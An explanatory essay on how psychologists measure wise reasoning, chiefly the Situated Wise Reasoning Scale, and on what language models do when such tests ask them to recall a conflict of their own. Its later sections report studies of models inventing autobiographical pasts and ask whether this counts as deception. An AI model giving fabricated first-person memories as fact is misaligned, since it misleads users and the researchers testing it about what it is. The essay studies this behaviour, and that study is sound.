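# Wisdom tests that ask for a remembered conflict, and the answers language models invent

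## How psychologists measure wisdom, and what a language model lacks

Since the 1980s, psychologists have been building wisdom measures, which are tests meant to score how wisely a person thinks or lives. In most of them, people agree or disagree with general statements or talk through difficult life problems. In a few, researchers ask people to recall a real conflict from their own lives, such as a disagreement with a colleague a few weeks ago, and then to rate how they reasoned during it.

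Researchers have also begun to give psychological tests to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model has no colleague it could have argued with a few weeks ago, but it may still describe such a conflict and rate itself on it. Someone then has to decide what the resulting score means.

### Wise reasoning

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of wisdom. Glück's textbook chapter *Wisdom* lists twelve, some of which treat wisdom as a kind of expert knowledge about life and others as a type of personality. Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle some of these disputes, and *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020) sets out the common model they produced.

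The measures that matter most here have a narrower target, wise reasoning: ways of thinking about a hard social problem that psychologists link to wisdom. Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, sort these into five groups:

- intellectual humility, which means recognizing the limits of what one knows
- attention to change and to the several ways a situation might unfold
- taking the other person's perspective
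- searching for a compromise or a resolution
- looking at the event as an outsider would

*Wise reasoning*, by Oakes, Brienza and colleagues, illustrates these with a letter from a woman to an advice columnist. Her husband is very political, and around election time he shows visiting friends his favorite news clips. She thinks the friends sit through it out of politeness. She leaves the room when he starts. She has asked him to stop, but he refuses, and she wants to know how to persuade him.

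On this account, if she reasoned wisely, she would start by admitting that she does not fully know why he does it and that he may not always behave this way. She would consider how the evening looks to him and to the friends, and whether some arrangement could suit both. She might also ask why it upsets her so much. To take an outsider's view, she would imagine how the matter would look to a neighbor who dropped in and had no stake in it.

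None of this settles what she should do, and Oakes and colleagues say explicitly that the principles do not single out one solution. That makes wise reasoning awkward to measure, because a test of it can't have an answer key as an arithmetic test does. The test has to score how a person thinks, so the psychologist needs some way to find out what that thinking was.

### Three families of measure

The easiest way to measure wisdom is with a global self-report scale, a questionnaire about the respondent's character in general rather than a particular event. In Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, respondents rate on a five-point scale how much they agree with 39 statements, such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem."

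But the scores reflect who people think they are. Glück gives the example of an item from another scale, "I am good at identifying subtle emotions within myself." A reflective person knows how hard that is and will probably agree only in part, while someone who never notices subtle emotions may sincerely tick "fully agree." The scales are also easy to fake. Glück suggests filling in a short one twice, once as oneself and once as a very wise person would. People can do the second round without being wise if they have a fair idea of how wise people describe themselves.

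A hypothetical dilemma is a described problem, not from the respondent's life, that the respondent reasons about. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his co-workers developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. A typical problem reads: "A fifteen-year-old girl wants to move out of her family home immediately." Participants think aloud about what one could consider and do, for as long as they like. Ten trained raters then read the transcript, two for each of five criteria:

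- factual knowledge about life
- practical knowledge of how to handle problems and give advice
- awareness that people's values differ
- awareness that life stage and circumstances shape what people do
- recognition and management of uncertainty

Each rater marks how close a response is to an ideal one on a scale from one to seven, and the score is the average of the ten marks. Igor Grossmann later built a similar method for wise reasoning specifically, using stories of social conflict and questions such as "What do you think will happen next?"

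This is much harder to fake than a questionnaire for anyone who does not know the criteria, but it is expensive, and the raters do not always agree. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) tested 170 people in Austria but transcribed and rated the interviews of only 94 to save money. The correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.47 for awareness of life circumstances to 0.72 for practical knowledge, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 none. A more serious concern is that people may find it much easier to talk well about a stranger's teenager than to deal with their own.

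A situation-anchored instrument is a questionnaire or interview about one specific event in the respondent's life, and is meant to get closer to real life. The main example is the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) of Brienza and colleagues, in which people recall a recent conflict and then rate 21 statements about what they did during it. The first is "Put myself in the other person's shoes." In an older, interview version, Glück and colleagues asked participants how they and their opponent had felt in an important past conflict, how they had dealt with it, what they thought of it today, and whether they had learned anything. Student coders then rated the transcripts for wisdom on a four-point scale.

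One reason to ask about a remembered conflict is that people's wisdom varies a great deal with the occasion. Oakes and colleagues describe a study in which adults in Berlin kept a diary for nine days, reconstructed the most challenging situation of each day and answered questions about their reasoning in it. The same person's answers on different days correlated at only about 0.20. If that is right, a general statement such as "I always try to look at all sides" averages over very different occasions, and nobody knows which of them the respondent had in mind.

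Watching people in situations that call for wisdom would be better still, but *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* notes that these situations are rare, difficult and emotionally challenging, and that researchers cannot reproduce them for a test. A situation-anchored instrument avoids this problem by asking respondents to recall a situation from their own lives.

### General and personal wisdom

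The three families also differ in whose life they concern. Ursula Staudinger, who worked on the Berlin paradigm with Baltes, separated general wisdom, which is about people and life at large, from personal wisdom, which is about oneself and one's own life, because some people are wise about other people's problems but not their own. Oakes and colleagues give the example of the Biblical King Solomon, who judged other people's disputes very wisely but showed little wisdom in his own affairs.

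Experimental evidence supports the asymmetry. Grossmann and Ethan Kross gave people hypothetical scenarios of infidelity and betrayed trust, and participants reasoned more wisely when they imagined a close friend as the victim than when they imagined themselves. Both groups considered hypothetical scenarios, so the difference cannot come from only one group remembering something. Thinking of the problem as one's own seems to be enough to produce the gap.

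Glück and colleagues class the Berlin paradigm as a measure of general wisdom and the self-report scales as measures of personal wisdom. By the same logic, the SWIS measures personal wisdom, since every item concerns something the respondent did in a quarrel of their own. So even for people, doing well on dilemmas about strangers is at best indirect evidence about what the SWIS is meant to measure.

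### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists cannot observe wisdom directly, as they can height. In psychology, a construct is the quality that a test is designed to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the test score as a measure of that quality. Validity applies to an interpretation of the score for a particular kind of respondent. The same English vocabulary test may be a decent measure of verbal ability among native speakers but useless among people who have just started learning English.

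Much of the evidence on whether a test measures wisdom comes from comparing its scores with something else. Two tests of the same construct should rank people similarly (convergent validity). A test should also not measure some other construct under a new name (discriminant validity). Wise reasoning does fairly well on this second criterion, because Oakes and colleagues report only weak relations with standard intelligence tests. Glück and colleagues used newspapers and radio to invite the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate particularly wise people, and compared 47 nominees with 123 other people on four wisdom measures. None of the four was better than the rest by absolute standards, and Glück and colleagues note that correlations among wisdom measures are surprisingly low.

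Because the correlations are low, whether people appear to become wiser with age depends on the test, according to Glück. On Grossmann's measure, wise reasoning rises steadily into people's nineties. Scores on the Berlin paradigm rise between the ages of about 15 and 25 and then level off. On Ardelt's scale older groups do slightly worse, and on the SWIS the middle-aged score lowest. The tests probably measure different parts of a complex construct, which is a reason to be careful about calling what any one of them measures "wisdom".

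Another kind of evidence concerns how respondents arrive at their answers. If one pupil solves a set of equations and another copies the answer sheet, they get the same score, and a teacher has to know how each pupil got the answers to tell which score measures algebra. On the SWIS, people are meant to recall the conflict, consider what they thought and did at the time, and report it. A respondent who instead marked whatever a sensible person would have done could give the same answers.

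*AI Psychometrics* (2026) proposes to judge language models' questionnaire answers by convergent, discriminant and external validity. It counts external validity as achieved when the psychological models derived from the machine's responses align with those derived from people's. These checks are sensible, but they all compare answers with other answers. A respondent that had learned very well what human answers look like could in principle pass them all, even if it produced its answers in a quite different way from the one the test's makers had in mind.

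### Two kinds of memory

Wisdom tests that ask for a remembered conflict are meant to draw on episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished this from semantic memory, which is memory of facts. Remembering last Tuesday's fight in the kitchen, with the bill on the table, is episodic, while knowing that couples often fight about money is semantic. Knowledge about oneself can also be semantic, since a person may know that she is impatient without thinking of any occasion when she was.

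People can therefore fill in a global self-report scale largely from semantic memory. Brienza and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because people tend to flatter themselves when they summarize years of their own experience. They ask respondents what happened in the conflict, and where, when and how, to help them draw on episodic memory. Although people often misremember their quarrels, usually in their own favor, they are recalling a real event at which other people were present, so their account could be checked.

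### What a chat model has to answer from

Developers make a chat model in two broad stages. First they train a large neural network on an enormous amount of human text, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The text contains novels, memoirs, letters to advice columnists and a good deal of psychology, quite possibly including wisdom questionnaires. Then they train the network further on example conversations and feedback about its replies, so that it answers as a helpful assistant instead of just continuing the text it receives.

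The weights of a finished model normally stay fixed while people use it. The input varies, and it includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. The text that a model can draw on in this way is called the context window. By default, a new conversation starts with nothing from the previous one except what somebody places in its input. A developer may later train a new model on old conversations, but that is different from the model remembering them.

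Some products, however, now save notes or transcripts from earlier sessions and add the relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. Some agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using other software, do the same. A model in such a system may have a record of something it took part in. Unless stated otherwise, "a model" here means one in a fresh conversation, without such saved records.

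In Tulving's terms, which fit only loosely because he devised them for people, training gives the model something like a vast semantic memory. The model can draw on a great many accounts of other people's quarrels and on general knowledge about how quarrels go. Nothing in the ordinary setup corresponds to episodic memory. The model wrote some of the replies in its second stage of training, so it could be said to have taken part in exchanges of a kind. But that training only changed the model's weights, and it left no separate record of those exchanges for the model to consult when a researcher asks about last month's disagreement with a friend.

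Interest in testing models for wisdom comes largely from the hope that wiser models would be better to live with. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that systems with more intellectual humility and a better grasp of other perspectives would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, explain themselves better, cooperate better and be safer. Checking whether a model has these habits, or whether a change in its training has improved them, requires a test, and psychologists have already written tests for people. If a situation-anchored test is given to a model that has no situation to recall, and the model invents one, what does its score measure?

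## How a recalled conflict becomes a wisdom score

Only the 21 ratings count toward a respondent's SWIS score. What she writes about the conflict itself does not enter into it.

### Recalling the conflict

Brienza and colleagues asked participants to recall a difficult situation with a workmate or a friend from the past few months. It had to be a single disagreement rather than a recurring problem. According to Good Medicine's *event reconstruction for swis questions*, a printable copy of the recall form, the respondent must have been personally involved, but it doesn't matter who started it. Respondents picture the events, then write down or circle when the situation began, the day of the week and time of day, what they were doing, where they were, who was involved, whether that person shared their gender, and what thoughts came to mind.

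The form lets respondents circle "Don't remember" if they have forgotten the day or the time, but it has no option for someone who has had no such conflict.

Psychologists call this guided recall event reconstruction. Survey researchers, including Kahneman, developed it to get more accurate reports of what people felt and did during a particular episode. The details are supposed to work as cues, so someone who remembers standing in the office kitchen is more likely to remember what she thought there. Brienza and colleagues cite studies in which such reports came close to what people recorded on the spot when researchers prompted them during the day.

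Respondents then think about the same conflict and rate how much they did each of 21 things "while this situation was unfolding," on a scale from 1 (not at all) through 3 (somewhat) to 5 (very much). Before they start, they read that no statement is meant to be good or bad and that their answers are confidential.

### From 21 ratings to one number

Suppose a project manager remembers an argument with a colleague, one Thursday afternoon, about which of them would stay late to finish a client's report. Her ratings might look like this:

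| Component | One of its items | Her ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives (4 items) | "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective" | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Change and multiple outcomes (4 items) | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
| Intellectual humility (4 items) | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 |
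| Search for compromise or resolution (5 items) | "Considered first whether a compromise was possible in resolving the situation" | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 4.0 |
| Outsider's viewpoint (4 items) | "Tried to see the conflict from the point of view of an uninvolved person" | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

The project manager's score is the average of the five component averages, (3.0 + 3.5 + 2.0 + 4.0 + 1.5) / 5 = 2.8. Averaging within each component first keeps the search for compromise, which has five items, from counting more than the other components. When Brienza and colleagues scored 300 people this way, the mean was 2.94 for one conflict and 3.01 for another, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. Her self-reported reasoning is therefore about as wise as what most people report.

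In most of their studies, Brienza and colleagues scored respondents with a weighted sum of the five averages instead of a plain average. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which respondents differ most. The weights are fairly similar, except that the outsider's viewpoint counts for less. This score depends on who else is in the sample, whereas anyone can work out the plain average from a single questionnaire. They report that their main results held when they simply averaged the items.

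Brienza and colleagues started with 46 items and cut some of them. Nine of the original items were reversed, so agreeing with them indicated less wisdom. People tended to answer these nine alike whatever they were about, apparently because of the negative wording, so the researchers dropped them. This made the statistics tidier but left no item on which a wise reasoner would choose a low number, so someone who answers "very much" to every item gets a perfect 5. However, in one sample they mixed in seven statements that would be plausible in a conflict but have no theoretical link to wisdom. Answers to these either formed their own group or belonged to no group in particular, so people were probably reading the items and not just giving the same answer to all of them.

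The journal later published a correction to the article's online supplement, adding a clarifying note and further analyses of how the items group together. The correction does not change the scoring or any correlation given here. The evidence for exactly five components was not very strong. A model with one underlying factor fitted the answers almost as well on most indices, and Brienza and colleagues chose the five-factor model because it did best on an index that combines fit with a penalty for complexity.

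### Why the ratings concern one event

People can't accurately report how they usually reason in a conflict, though asking them would be quicker than having them recall a particular one. According to *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026), an accurate answer would require them to remember all the relevant occasions, judge their conduct on each, and combine the judgments into one number. They probably give whatever answer seems appropriate instead.

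Rudnev and colleagues describe a "humility paradox" that resembles Glück's point about the emotions item. The least humble people could score highest on a general self-rating of humility because they don't notice their own arrogance.

Brienza and colleagues tested whether people's answers were self-flattering by giving them a second questionnaire, meant to identify those who describe themselves too favorably. Its self-deception items, such as "I never regret my decisions," measure overconfidence. Its impression-management items, such as "I never cover up my mistakes," measure the habit of overreporting good behavior and underreporting bad. A respondent gets a point only for a 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, presumably because hardly anyone could truthfully agree that strongly. If a wisdom test is free of self-flattery, its scores should be nearly unrelated to scores on either set of items.

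These are the correlations:

| Wisdom measure | Self-deception | Impression management |
|---|---|---|
| SWIS | -.05 | .07 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | .17 | .22 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .36 | .40 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | .23 | .24 |
| SWIS-like items, reworded as general statements | .17 | .30 |

The three named scales below the SWIS are all global self-report scales, and people who flatter themselves score higher on each of them. These people score hardly any higher on the SWIS, although one of its components, the search for compromise, correlated at .13 with impression management.

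A test of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself, gave the same result. Participants read a description of the self-serving bias and rated how prone to it they and the average American were. People with higher scores on the global scales were more inclined to rate themselves as less prone than the average American, with correlations from .18 to .25, whereas the correlation for the SWIS was practically zero.

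### Does the recall step remove the bias?

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether the SWIS does better because its items are less flattering than those on other scales. Brienza and colleagues rewrote some of the items as general statements, such as "I keep an eye out for ways things might change over time," and the correlations with self-deception and impression management returned. They concluded that the SWIS does better because it uses a concrete situation and event reconstruction, not because of how its items are worded.

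This control was sensible but looser than it looks. The SWIS figures come from about 700 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, while the figures for the reworded items come from about 500 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students rated their agreement with 14 statements, rather than 21, on a six-point scale. Brienza and colleagues then dropped one statement because it did not fit with the others. The students also took a shorter test of flattery, with five self-deception items and five impression-management items, where the adults had 20 of each. Only three of the students' impression-management items counted, because the other two proved unreliable.

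The short flattery test is probably the least of these worries. Its impression-management part was less reliable than the full version (.66 against .76), but unreliability normally pulls a correlation toward zero, so it can't easily explain the students' higher correlation. The change of population matters more, because twenty-year-olds earning course credit may present themselves differently from adults paid fifty cents, and nobody answered both versions.

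Even if the difference is real, it is unclear which part of the procedure produces it. SWIS respondents think of one event, reconstruct it, read a reminder about confidentiality, and rate past actions instead of their present character. Any of these might make their answers less self-flattering. To separate them, a researcher could randomly assign people from a single pool to three groups. The first would rate the 21 statements for what they generally do, the second for a conflict they only call to mind, and the third for a conflict they have reconstructed in full. None of the eight studies Brienza and colleagues report includes this comparison, so the evidence that event reconstruction itself reduces self-flattery is indirect.

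Scores can be free of this kind of bias and still be inaccurate. If everyone overstated their wisdom in the quarrel by one point, the correlation with self-flattery would stay near zero. People might also choose a quarrel in which they behaved well. Brienza and colleagues did not make the obvious check of asking the other person in the conflict, although they suggest ratings by informants as a next step. Their one comparison with outside observers concerned the conflict in Ukraine, where respondents had no quarrel of their own to remember. The correlations are evidence that a high SWIS score isn't merely a by-product of a general habit of self-flattery, but they don't show how well people remember their reasoning.

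### Do the scores go with wiser behavior?

Brienza and colleagues also looked at whether people with high SWIS scores behave differently. Many wisdom theorists hold that wisdom consists in balancing one's own interests against other people's, so the researchers tested for this balance in several ways.

One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma about fishing. Each fisher does better by trawling, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all hold back than if all trawl. People with higher SWIS scores were somewhat more likely to hold back (a correlation of .17 among 261 people). In a similar game, where players could take chips from a common pot, the correlation was .12 and fell just short of statistical significance. The players' pay did not depend on their choices in either game.

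Another test concerned the recalled conflict itself. Participants rated how important it had been to assert themselves (influence, *I*) and how important to go along with the other person (adjustment, *A*). Brienza and colleagues computed balance as

(*I* + *A*) / 2 − |*I* − *A*|

so that someone with ratings of 4 and 2 gets 3 − 2 = 1, and someone with two 3s gets 3. In the study where 300 people each rated two conflicts, the correlation between balance and the SWIS was .19 for one conflict and .33 for the other.

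These correlations are stronger than those from the games, but they are worse evidence because both scores depend on how a person uses a rating scale. If someone rates everything one point too high, her SWIS score rises by a point. Her balance score does too, because *I* and *A* both rise and the gap between them stays the same. This habit alone could produce some of the correlation. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since scores on the global wisdom scales were mostly unrelated to balance or were associated with less of it. The games give better evidence because the choice to trawl or hold back doesn't depend on how generously someone rates things, and they show only a small relation.

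### What one conflict says about a person

Even honest and accurate ratings describe only one conflict. Brienza and colleagues had 290 people retake the SWIS after two years or more, about any conflict they chose, and the two scores correlated at .48. In the two-conflict study, people rated both conflicts in one session, and the survey software required a different kind of opponent in each, such as a friend and then a family member. Those two scores correlated at only .29.

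Scores for two conflicts recalled in the same half hour agreed less than scores for two conflicts recalled years apart, which seems odd. Brienza and colleagues had anticipated the likely reason: people free to choose which conflict to recall may have picked a similar one the second time.

A researcher who wants to know how wisely someone reasons in general therefore has to collect several conflicts. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough idea of how many. If scores from single conflicts correlate at *r*, the average over *k* conflicts has a reliability of

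*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .48, three conflicts give a reliability of about .73, just above Brienza and colleagues' target of .70. With *r* = .29, three conflicts give only .55, and it takes six to reach the target. Brienza and colleagues suggest using three conflicts of at least two different kinds as a practical compromise.

Rudnev and colleagues have since used this idea in a test of intellectual humility alone. Respondents recall three recent disagreements: one they choose, one in which they turned out to be wrong and one in which they turned out to be right. For each, they report the time, the place, what they were doing and what they thought, then say whether they did each of six things, such as listening carefully. If they say yes, they are asked how much. The researchers chose this format partly because rural Hondurans in pilot interviews had trouble with numerical ratings.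 These interviewees also found it easier to discuss situations from their own lives than hypothetical ones.

Rudnev and colleagues then interviewed 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages and ran the questionnaire online in the United States in English and Spanish. Between 74 and 81% of the variance in humility came from differences between one person's disagreements rather than differences between people. The study's design contributed to this, because it asked for a case of being wrong and a case of being right so that people would respond differently. A random sample of someone's disagreements might vary less, but the result agrees well with the correlation of .29 on the SWIS.

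They also gave their English-speaking participants the SWIS about the freely chosen disagreement. Humility in that disagreement correlated with all five SWIS components, from .13 for the outsider's viewpoint to .53 for considering other perspectives. The correlations disappeared when the same SWIS answers were compared with humility in a different disagreement. Respondents' answers evidently depend on the particular event they have in mind, as they must in a test about a specific situation.

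This instrument has some reversed items, so Rudnev and colleagues could estimate people's tendency to agree with items regardless of content separately from their humility. That tendency correlated with a desire to look good, but the humility scores did not. The SWIS has no reversed items, so its scores can't be corrected in the same way.

Rudnev and colleagues discarded 280 of 637 online respondents to the English version and 298 of 534 to the Spanish one, mostly on suspicion that the answers came from bots. Some had entered "Good study" where they should have named the person they disagreed with, or "Very good" where they should have named the place. In the English version, participants earned $3 if they could recall only one situation, $5 for two, and $10 for completing everything, so they had a reason to come up with more. The researchers could use the open questions to detect nonsense,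 but not a believable account of a disagreement that never took place.

### When someone else does the rating

In autobiographical interviews, participants describe a real episode and raters score what they say. Glück and colleagues, for example, ask about important past conflicts. Mickler and Staudinger have a coding scheme for people's reflections on themselves. Brienza and colleagues acknowledge that such methods show how people reason about concrete situations, but object that they are costly and that different situations need different codebooks, which makes the scores hard to compare.

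In the interviews by Glück and colleagues, participants also describe how they see the conflict now, while SWIS respondents rate only what they did as it unfolded. Someone who behaved foolishly ten years ago and now understands why could do well in the interview but, if she is honest, badly on the SWIS. An interview can therefore pick up some wisdom even when the participant has forgotten how she reasoned at the time, if she remembers the conflict well enough to reflect on it.

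### Swartwood's objection

The philosopher Swartwood, in *Can we measure practical wisdom?*, raises a problem that has nothing to do with memory. It would apply to a respondent who remembers everything and reports it honestly. He argues roughly as follows:

1. We can be confident that a test measures a high-level achievement only if the test is tied to a clear and representative account of success in that field.
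2. Practical wisdom is a high-level achievement.
3. Success in practical wisdom means grasping what one ought to do, all things considered, in particular situations.
4. No current wisdom test is tied to an account of success in such decisions.
5. So we can't be confident that any of them measures practical wisdom or its components.

He supports the first premise with chess and teaching. Because chess players win or lose, researchers can check which tests predict winning. Psychologists therefore know that choosing the best move in a given position is a good test of chess skill and that remembering positions is a poor one. In a large study of teachers, trained raters watched videos of lessons and scored them for accepted good practices, such as giving quality feedback, but the scores poorly predicted how much pupils learned. One explanation is that good practice depends on the pupil, since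 a critical remark that makes one child work harder may discourage another.

Swartwood thinks that decisions about how to live depend on context even more. In one of his examples, Maryam, a teacher, suspects that her friend's three-year-old son is autistic. The friend distrusts psychologists and has made clear that she doesn't want Maryam's opinion, but early help could do the boy a lot of good. Maryam may see her friend's side, admit that she is no expert, think through what could happen and look for a compromise. She could truthfully tick 5 on most SWIS items. But she would still have to decide how much her friend's feelings should count against the boy's interests, and she could get that wrong. A clever political strategist might also be very good at taking other people's perspectives but use the skill badly.

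So on his view the SWIS tests for prerequisites of practical wisdom, much as a test on the rules of chess covers something that every good player knows and most bad players know too. He still thinks research on wise reasoning gives the most promising current account of those prerequisites.

The best reply, I would say on behalf of the scale's users, is to accept the argument and claim less.

Brienza and colleagues set out to measure certain ways of thinking, which a test can do without showing who makes the best decisions. Swartwood calls limiting the claim in this way "distancing" and regrets it, because most people, including many wisdom researchers, assume that wisdom leads to good decisions. But his own example of teaching suggests that the narrower claim is respectable. He doubts that passing standardized tests is the real goal of teaching, yet he accepts that researchers can measure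 how good a teacher is at getting pupils to pass them. He also doubts that anyone will ever write down what counts as success in living well, since no set of rules seems to cover it. If he is right about that, the narrower claim is the only one a wisdom test can support.

### What the recall step needs

On the narrower reading, a high SWIS score means that the respondent reasoned in certain ways during one quarrel. For the score to be evidence even of that, five things have to be true:

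1. **The event happened.** If the project manager never argued with anyone about the client's report, there is nothing for her ratings to be right or wrong about.
2. **The respondent was a party to it.** She may know every detail of a quarrel between two colleagues, but the items concern what she did in it herself.
3. **The respondent reasoned during it.** The reasoning can be poor. Someone who thought only about winning can truthfully tick "not at all" for most items, and her low score is a correct one. But there has to have been some thinking at the time for the ratings to describe.
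4. **A trace of that reasoning remains.** She may remember that they argued and who stayed late, and have lost all memory of what went through her mind.
5. **The ratings depend on that trace.** Had she reasoned differently on that Thursday, she would now tick different numbers. This fails if she remembers perfectly well but ticks what a sensible person would have done. It can also fail in an honest respondent, because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

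Each condition depends on the ones above it, so a respondent who fails one also fails those below it. The reconstruction questions are meant to help people find the memory trace, and the low correlations with flattery are some evidence that their ratings depend on that trace. Brienza and colleagues did not check whether the conflicts had happened. They hardly needed to with human adults, since most have argued with a friend or workmate in the past few months.

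## What models do when asked to recall a conflict of their own

If a woman who has never smoked is asked when she quit, no date she gives can be correct. The question presupposes, or takes for granted, that she once smoked. When a question's presupposition is false, no direct answer is right, so she can only reject the question by saying that she never smoked.

The SWIS puts a language model in the same position, at least in a fresh conversation. The recall step and each of the 21 items assume that the respondent had a difficult disagreement with a friend or workmate in the past few months. Low ratings don't avoid the problem, because a model that answers "not at all" to "Put myself in the other person's shoes" is still describing a quarrel that never happened, one in which it ignored the other side.

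### Four ways to answer

A model could respond to the recall step in roughly four ways. The quotations illustrating them are made-up examples, not the output of any model.

A model can say that it has no such past: "I have no friends or workmates and no memory of earlier conversations, so there isn't a disagreement I can recall." This is the only one of the four responses in which the model rejects the question's assumption that it has a conflict to remember.

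A model can reinterpret the question to fit its own situation, answering, "The closest thing for me was a user who wanted me to call his essay finished when I thought the argument had a gap." This sounds more candid than a story about an office, since models do discuss essays with users. But unless the exchange appears earlier in the conversation or in a saved record, the model has no access to it. Testers should probably worry most about this answer, because it is the easiest false one to believe.

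A model asked to recall a conflict of its own can invent one: "In March my colleague Dana and I fell out over who would present our results. I was annoyed at first, but then I saw that she had done most of the analysis."

Or it can answer as a declared character: "As Ruth, the retired nurse you asked me to play: my sister and I argued at Easter about selling our mother's house." Anyone who reads the whole transcript can see that someone asked for Ruth. (Researchers can also write Ruth's life story in advance, which is a different procedure with its own problems.)

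Real answers may mix these behaviors. For example, a model can deny having a past in its first sentence and then fill in all 21 ratings. A program that reads only the numbers will score that answer like any other respondent's.

Nobody appears to have published SWIS results for a language model, at least in preprints, where such work usually comes out first. The closest work is a proposal by Johnson and colleagues to start a wisdom benchmark from tasks that measure wise reasoning in people, but they would use new, detailed scenarios rather than remembered conflicts. How often models would give each kind of answer is therefore unknown, and the evidence has to come from similar cases.

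One of these, *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024), is about false presuppositions in general. It describes prompts that refer a model to a section that does not exist, and the models tried to follow the instruction anyway. This is only a hint that models tend to go along with questions about a conflict they never had, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and a missing section is easier to ignore than the lack of a personal past.

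### Confabulation and its neighbors

An invented past is usually called confabulation, a term from medicine. Some patients, usually after brain damage, give false accounts of their past and believe them. A man who has been in the hospital for a month might tell his doctor that he spent yesterday at the office. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* borrows a clinical description of this, "honest lying," and the term "provoked confabulation," for false memories prompted by a question or conversation. If a model invents a conflict for the SWIS, provoked confabulation is the closer parallel.

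Writers on AI use "confabulation" more loosely. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) uses it for fluent, confident fabrication that fills gaps. Here it means a false account given as memory or self-knowledge, with no evident intent to deceive. The patient believes his story, but whether a model believes anything about its past is an open question, so this definition leaves belief out. A model also lacks the decades of real memories that surround the patient's false one.

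Whether the sentence about Dana is a confabulation depends on who says it and why. A person who says it to get sympathy, knowing there was no quarrel, is lying. A novelist who gives it to a narrator is writing fiction, and the readers know it. A model that produces it is role-playing if the user asked for a character, but confabulating if the user asked a plain question about the model's own past.

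Suppose the model instead claims that Dana is a famous psychologist who published a study of office conflict in 2019, but no such study exists. This is a factual hallucination, a false claim about the world, and a reader can check it by searching for the study. A search can't settle whether the quarrel happened, but anyone who understands how the model works can rule it out.

Models' self-reports can also be wrong about things other than a past. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) deals with models that claim capabilities they lack, and models can also give false explanations of how they reached an answer.

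### How often models invent a past

The most direct evidence comes from a July 2026 preprint, *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026). Chen mainly studied whether a model in a long conversation points users toward other people or presents itself as their only support, but also found models inventing pasts for themselves, which Chen calls self-confabulation.

Chen's first attempt to measure invented autobiographical details found almost none. In those conversations, the user relied more and more on the model, so it had little occasion to talk about itself. Chen then switched to material in which the user describes a concrete experience and asks the model to respond in kind. The model, a reasoning model that writes out working text (a trace) before it replies, invented autobiographical details on about 40% of these turns. They included pets, a recent breakup, and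 a working-class childhood with a specific mother.

| Condition | Turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| User leans on the model more and more | about 0% |
| User shares an experience and invites one in return | 39% in the trace, 36% in the reply |
| Plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Instruction that the model has no past | 1% |

Chen also added an unrelated rule as a placebo, and it did not remove the inventions. So the no-past instruction's effect came from its content rather than from the mere presence of an extra rule.

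Chen concludes from the 22% that inventing a past is a tendency of the model rather than compliance with a role. That is probably partly right, since the model still invents a past without the original prompt. But removing the prompt cuts the inventions by nearly half, so the prompt seems to have contributed a good deal.

The study has serious limits. Chen doesn't name the model or give the number of turns, so readers can't work out a margin of error or tell whether the result applies to any widely used assistant. Chen apparently used an automated judge to count the invented pasts. Human raters agreed very well at the extremes of the relational scale and hardly at all in the middle, but Chen gives no agreement figure for invented pasts. This may matter less than it sounds, since it is easier to spot an invented childhood than to rate a relationship. The material was also meant to elicit invented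 pasts, so the rate is presumably far below 40% when a user asks for something like help with a spreadsheet.

The SWIS might produce more inventions than this or fewer. Its recall step invites invention more strongly in one respect, because a respondent who claims no past has nothing to write on the form. Chen's model could reply warmly without claiming any past, and on most turns it did. But nobody in the SWIS shares a painful experience first, so there is less pressure to reciprocate, and a questionnaire may well prompt a model to answer as an AI. The fall from 39% to 1% suggests that the instructions surrounding the test could matter more than the test itself.

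The model matters too. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, prompted three models to reply as peers to people caring for relatives with dementia. Human peers on the forums they studied often answer with stories about their own parents or spouses. The researchers read about 200 replies from each model to see what became of these stories:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct claimed experience of its own ("I've been in similar situations") and sometimes led into advice with it, but generally without concrete detail.
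- GPT-4o-mini turned the claim into one about caregivers in general, such as "Many caregivers share these feelings."
- MedGemma, a small medical model, mostly reflected the user's feelings back.

Word counts fit this pattern. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human replies, 1.7% of Llama's, 0.9% of MedGemma's and 0.2% of GPT-4o-mini's. The counts are only an indirect sign, since a reply can use "I" without describing a past, as in "I understand". All three models are small or old by current standards, but given the same kind of request, only one typically described a past of its own.

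Models invent even more readily when they write about someone else. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* compared a model's first-person diary entries for a real person with independent records of that person's life. The model produced a scene that the records did not support on 96.7% of days. Some of those scenes may have happened, because records of a life have gaps. Still, a model that writes unsupported scenes this often could easily make up an office quarrel.

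### Is an invented past a deception?

Chen calls self-confabulation "a deception on its own terms." The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model has no autobiography.
2. So any first-person past it gives is false by construction.
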